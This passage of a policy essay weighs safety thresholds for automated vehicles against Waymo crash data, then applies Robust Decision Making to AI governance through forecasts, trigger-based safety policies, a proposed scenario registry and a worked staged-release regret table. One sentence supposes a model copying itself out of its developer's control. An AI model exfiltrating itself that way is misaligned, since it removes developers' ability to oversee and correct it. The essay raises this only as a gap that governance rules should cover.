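The study ranks policies by total deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a falling total can hide a rising risk for particular people. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives overall but exposes pedestrians to a new risk so that people in cars can be safer.

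They raise a similar objection about time. If early automated cars are dangerous, people on the road today bear the risk while future road users get the benefit. This is a strong argument against releasing cars that are worse than human drivers in the hope that they will improve. It is weaker against a 10% rule, which requires the average risk to fall from the first day, though some groups could still be worse off.

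Kalra and Groves treat the public's lower tolerance for machine errors as a practical obstacle. Koopman and Widen's point is partly moral, and would still apply even if the public accepted the cars. RDM can take it into account, because analysts can report deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants separately instead of adding them up. Kalra and Groves note that their model can measure outcomes other than deaths, but someone would have to supply separate risk estimates for each group. People would still have to decide how much extra risk to pedestrians, if any, is justified by fewer deaths overall.

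The "average human driver" is also a questionable standard. National crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted driving, so Goodall describes a car that matches them as "somewhere between drunk and sober." He estimated the crash rate of a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver from a study that recorded more than 3,500 people over 30 million miles. Such driving made up 18.7% of the sample but 12.3% of the crashes, which gives a rate of 13.5 crashes per million miles, 33% lower than the 20.2 for all driving.

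A car that is 10% safer than average would have about 18.2 crashes per million miles, 35% more than Goodall's model driver. Inattention accounts for nearly all of the gap, and removing drunk driving alone barely changes the rate. But Goodall's figures include many minor collisions. Alcohol plays a much larger part in deaths, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol.

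A fleet's safety depends on the cars as well as the drivers. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated fleet that is 10% safer only because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The fleet would pass the safety test even if the computer drove worse than a person in the same car. A fair test would compare new automated cars with new human-driven cars on similar roads. Road type alone can change the death rate by a factor of five, according to Pennsylvania data they cite.

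None of this makes waiting for 90% save more lives in the model. A sober driver is a better standard for judging whether a company has built a vehicle that drives carefully. But automated vehicles also replace drunk drivers, so the average driver is roughly the right comparison for counting lives saved, provided that the vehicles replace a typical mix of driving. If they mostly replace taxis or careful commuters, they will save fewer lives than the average suggests.

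Regulators would also struggle to enforce a 10% rule. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring a death rate to within 10% requires data on about 384 deaths, or about 35 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. A regulator would have to use injuries or minor crashes instead and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell, before a car was in wide use, whether it had reached a given level of safety.

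### What robotaxis have shown

In the study's scenarios, consumers bought automated cars in 2020. The vehicles instead arrived mainly as robotaxis, and most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the largest American operator and a subsidiary of Alphabet. The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. They read reports of Waymo's crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

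Waymo would therefore have met a 10% standard for crashes but failed a 75% one. It would have met both for injury crashes, which were 81% lower according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) cautions that differences in what counts as reportable may explain San Francisco's figure. A legal threshold would have to specify the kind of crash and the city, which the model's single safety percentage does not do.

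The comparison has other limits. Waymo did not run driverless cars on freeways during the study period, and empty robotaxis have no occupants to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the effect of empty vehicles using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. About 52% of the more serious driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was injured in 28% of these driverless crashes and in 66% of comparable human ones. When Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This analysis covers how harmful crashes are once they happen, so it does not change the finding that driverless cars crash less often.

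The data only loosely fit the assumption of improvement. Waymo's own researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, as Jang recounts. By September 2026 the company had driven 271 million miles and reported 82% fewer, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), so the advantage had hardly changed over almost forty times the distance. The two comparisons cover different cities and use different methods, so new and harder streets may have hidden real progress. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew but the rate per mile fell. Even a clear improvement would not show how quickly the same cars would have improved in testing, which the argument about deployment depends on.

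Adoption is easier to check, and it is far behind the published scenario. If automated vehicles' share of all miles had grown at a steady rate to reach 80% after 40 years, they would have accounted for about 12% of American driving by 2026. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), less than 0.01% of the national total. RAND offered the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, but most of the scenario's benefit depends on early cars spreading widely.

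Robotaxis also add travel. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile it replaces in a private car and is 10% safer per mile, it would have 80% more crashes per trip. With Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes, it would still have 64% fewer injury crashes per trip. A 10% threshold is therefore much riskier for a robotaxi fleet than for the privately owned cars in RAND's example.

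The evidence so far favors Waymo on the objections about groups and baselines. According to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, Waymo's reported advantage is larger for pedestrians and cyclists than overall. The advantage also holds against newer human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data from 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the latest models. These averages could still miss a smaller group at higher risk. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists automated vehicles driving past stopped school buses and blocking fire trucks, which may injure nobody and so never appear in the injury figures.

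Waymo's record cannot show how the public would respond to cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo's cars are much safer than that. It is also still weak evidence about deaths, the outcome used in the RAND study. At the average rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need 44 years to cover 8.8 billion miles.

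## Applying the method to AI policy

Kalra's own work on AI has been about vehicles. According to RAND, she led its research on automated-vehicle policy and testified on it at three congressional hearings. RAND otherwise describes her field as climate change, decarbonization and decision-making methods. She appears to have published no proposals for AI policy more broadly. Her closest link to it is as one of two reviewers whom Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) thank in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, their account of a workshop on AI governance.

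The proposals for using RDM's ideas on AI therefore come from other people. One of them is her frequent co-author Lempert. In *Bezos World or Levelers*, Lempert (2019) complained that the policy debate mostly extrapolated current trends, and explored how AI might make very different societies possible.

### Why AI policy is deeply uncertain

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The same month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave a lower chance despite the later deadline, though the two forecasts don't describe exactly the same event. Erdil's median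 estimate for full automation was 2040.

Forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's authors now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Before this update, the author with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A law based on the earlier forecast could have been out of date before it took effect.

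Experts disagree about the right model as well as the probabilities. Economic forecasts for AI range from stagnation to explosive growth, and *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) traces the gap to three assumptions. Even if experts agreed on a forecast, it would not settle how much growth a country should give up to lower the risk of a disaster. AI policy therefore meets all three parts of the definition of deep uncertainty, although any one would be enough.

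Some of this uncertainty may not last. Shenk argues that people can already test predictions based on each of the three assumptions, whereas a water planner may wait decades to learn which climate model was right. But governments have to write rules before the tests are finished.

### One full analysis and several borrowings

RAND does not name AI among the areas where it uses RDM, but it has published an RDM analysis of AI policy. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of futures. The study's economic model separates "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out. The futures differed in the speed of automation, the productivity it brings and how much production tasks depend on one another.

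All of the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whether the goal was growth or limiting inequality. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads on its own. This result helps people who disagree about AI because it reduces a broad argument to two conditions they can watch.

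However, its robustness covers only what the study measured. Sytsma tracked income and inequality, so a policy that raised growth but made a catastrophe more likely would still score well. Sytsma also defines robustness as the "probability" of reaching a goal across the scenarios, which raises the same doubt about counting futures as in Lima.

Three other recent papers borrow RDM's ideas without running the analysis. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) does so most directly. In these policies, AI companies name the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will adopt if they find them. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear triggers for stricter safeguards. These triggers work much like signposts, but they concern each company's own models and treat each hazard separately. They do not cover, for example, a model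 that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further.

Mengesha recommends RDM by name as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Companies might post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The registry resembles an agree-on-decisions process, since the parties can compare planned responses without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

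It also addresses competition among AI developers, where one company's caution may achieve little if its rivals go ahead. This difficulty hardly arose in Lima, where a single utility could carry out most of its own plan. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a shared disaster only if their combined contributions were large enough. When they didn't know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

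Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, offer principles rather than model runs. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, to adapt rules as conditions change, and to set risk thresholds that allow for sudden, cascading failures. They argue for acting early partly by pointing to pandemics, in which border closures work best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. This raises some doubt about using RDM's adaptive plans for AI, since they postpone costly steps until a signpost appears, and the signpost might appear at the same time as the harm.

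*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) is the most general of the three. The "Great Acceleration" is the rapid growth since about 1950 in human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert argues that expert predictions can undermine trust in such a period, and that experts should instead use several models and work out robust solutions with the public. The abstract does not mention AI or report an RDM run.

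### Four features of a robust rule

Kalra and colleagues drew on earlier work by Hallegatte to list four features that can make a decision robust: low regret, reversibility, safety margins and short time horizons. They were writing about infrastructure, but each feature has a counterpart in AI rules.

Kalra and her co-authors give fixing leaks in water pipes as an example of a low-regret decision, because it helps in almost any climate. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents might be similar, since it costs relatively little and would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Tawil (2026) argues similarly in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing whether AI will destroy jobs, reshape them or create new ones. Kalra and her co-authors warn, though, that the success of a quick fix for a present problem can also depend on later conditions.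 An expensive retraining program for jobs that AI soon takes over would be an example.

To illustrate reversibility, Kalra and colleagues compare two decisions about land that might flood. A city that forbids building can lift the ban if the land proves safe, but a city that allows building may later have to abandon or defend whole neighborhoods. Similarly, an AI developer can release a withheld model later but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded. In *Artificial intelligence*, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation also cites the possible irreversibility of AI harms as a reason for trial schemes and staged deployment. Kalra and colleagues add that reversibility has value but doesn't automatically outweigh other considerations. A ban on building does harm while it lasts, and so does delaying a useful technology, as the vehicle study found.

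Safety margins are harder to carry over. In 2008 Copenhagen's water managers designed drains for 70% more runoff than they then had. The extra capacity was cheap at the design stage, and climate models suggested that it would cover almost any change this century. An AI regulator could similarly require stronger safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but it would have nothing like the climate models to show how wide the margin should be. Kolt and colleagues recall that OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, when earlier models had solved 2%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). A single release could have wiped out a margin that looked generous under the earlier models. A very wide margin risks false alarms, which, as Mengesha notes, damage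 a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

The last feature is a short time horizon. Foresters can plant species that they will harvest sooner, and legislators can write rules that expire unless someone renews them. A short life is useful only if people use evidence to decide what happens next. The October 2023 US executive order on AI lasted 15 months, but it ended because a new president revoked it. The EU's AI Act lets officials amend its list of high-risk uses, yet Kolt and colleagues find it unclear what information would lead them to do so. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since no rule can anticipate every case.

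Mengesha wants the triggers written down in advance, and people working on jobs policy are similarly split. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* reports on a workshop where some groups wanted trigger points that would automatically expand unemployment insurance. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. If they are right, an adaptive plan needs a legal commitment as well as a signpost.

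### Who decides which futures are plausible?

Suppose a government must decide how a company may release a powerful new model. It can allow immediate release, require staged release to successively larger groups of users, or make the company wait. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss if benign | Loss if troublesome | Loss if catastrophic | Largest regret without the catastrophic future | Largest regret with it |
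|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0 | 12 | 100 | 6 | 85 |
| Staged release | 4 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| Waiting | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If the government considers only the benign and troublesome futures, staged release has the smallest maximum regret, at 4. If it also considers the catastrophic future, where staged release loses 40 and waiting loses only 15, the maximum regret of staged release rises to 25. Waiting then has the smallest maximum regret, at 15.

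Nobody has said how likely the catastrophe is. A one-in-a-million chance changes the ranking as much as an even chance, so anyone who controls the list of futures can control the result. Mengesha would give that job to an independent technical panel with rotating members, which should make it harder for companies to keep awkward scenarios off the list, though someone still has to appoint the panel. Kalra and colleagues would include every participant's beliefs. That is fairer, but under a rule that minimizes the largest regret, it would give a veto to whoever imagines the worst disaster.

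Other decision rules are also sensitive to where analysts set the threshold. RDM is often associated with "robust satisficing," which means choosing an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) compares several ways of making this norm precise. In the invented example, if any loss up to 15 is good enough, waiting is good enough in all three futures and is the best choice, but if the limit is 10, it is good enough in none and is the worst.

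RDM isn't meant to leave the choice to any such rule. Kalra and colleagues write that these analyses "do not make the decisions for decision makers." They want the results to inform discussion of questions such as whether the conditions in which an option fails are likely enough to justify choosing another.

In the example, waiting has a lower expected loss than staged release only if the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 26–31%, depending on how likely the other two futures are. Immediate release can be the best of the three options only if the chance is below about 6%. Two officials who put it at 10% and 20% can therefore agree on staged release without settling their disagreement. Officials who put it at 2% and 40% may not agree, and the analysis cannot show which estimate is right.

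This is a good reply to the objection that RDM gives pessimists a veto, but the officials still need evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

In RDM, the participants would also go back and improve the options. They might add a rule that halts the staged release at the first sign of serious harm. If the rule cut the loss in the catastrophic future from 40 to below 30, without increasing the loss in the other futures, staged release would again have the smallest maximum regret. Whether a halt rule could do that is a factual question, and there is no trusted model for answering it.

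### Working without a trusted model

The Lima team could model a known network of rivers, reservoirs and treatment plants, but nobody has a comparable simulation of how releasing an AI system might lead to a catastrophe. Such a simulation is hard to build partly because harm can spread through systems that depend on each other. Kolt and colleagues imagine AI running the water supply that cools the data centers AI runs on, so that one failure could lead to another.

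The models that do exist are mostly economic. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* used repeated runs with randomly drawn inputs to compare an economy that embraces AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. On average, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year. But that scenario leaves out the danger, because it assumes that people have solved AI safety and alignment, so the agents reliably do what people intend.

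Using several rival models helps with some questions. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examined scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. If a tax or benefit reform works under all of them, people who disagree about AI's economic effects have a reason to support it. But their agreement is little evidence about catastrophic risk if every model leaves that risk out.

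Analysts could write deliberately crude models of the danger from AI. In one, harm might grow gradually with a system's abilities, while in another it might jump at a threshold nobody can see beforehand. Staged release should do well in the first model, because early users would reveal problems while they were small, but it could fail badly in the second. Comparing them would show that the case for staged release depends on getting a warning.

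Kalra and her co-authors say that RDM's framework can also guide qualitative, "heuristic" evaluations, which need fewer resources. The workshop that Lempert and colleagues ran in June 2024 shows both the attraction and the limits of working without a model. Twelve participants, including two former members of Congress, read about two desirable societies in 2045 and described how the world might have reached them. They also studied how earlier technologies had affected jobs, growth and monopolies. They identified several areas for action, including more flexible regulation and international cooperation.

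This technique, called backcasting, starts from success rather than a plan's possible failures. The organizers deliberately left out doomsday scenarios, so the workshop could not test whether any policy would still work in one. They recommended that future workshops use more data, involve a wider range of people and let participants write the scenarios.

A qualitative exercise can still stress-test a policy if it includes unfavorable scenarios. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's economic impacts before they arrive* describes a project that looks for recommendations that hold up in several scenarios. At its workshop, US participants generally favored training workers whether AI progress was fast or slow, while participants from elsewhere thought training mattered most if progress was slow. This difference shows that the case for training depends on more than the speed of AI progress. But a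 group can discuss only a few scenarios in a day, and without a model it can consider only the consequences that its members think of.

Info-Gap, another method in the 2014 paper, measures how wrong an estimate can be before a plan stops meeting its goal. A Californian water agency used it to examine how far it could have misjudged the chance of a pipeline to Alameda, an island city of 75,000 people, failing in an earthquake. AI regulators could ask how much less effective than expected a halt rule could be before waiting became the better policy. They could discuss that without a full simulation, but they would still need evidence from tests, drills and past incidents about how quickly developers notice harm and whether they can stop it.
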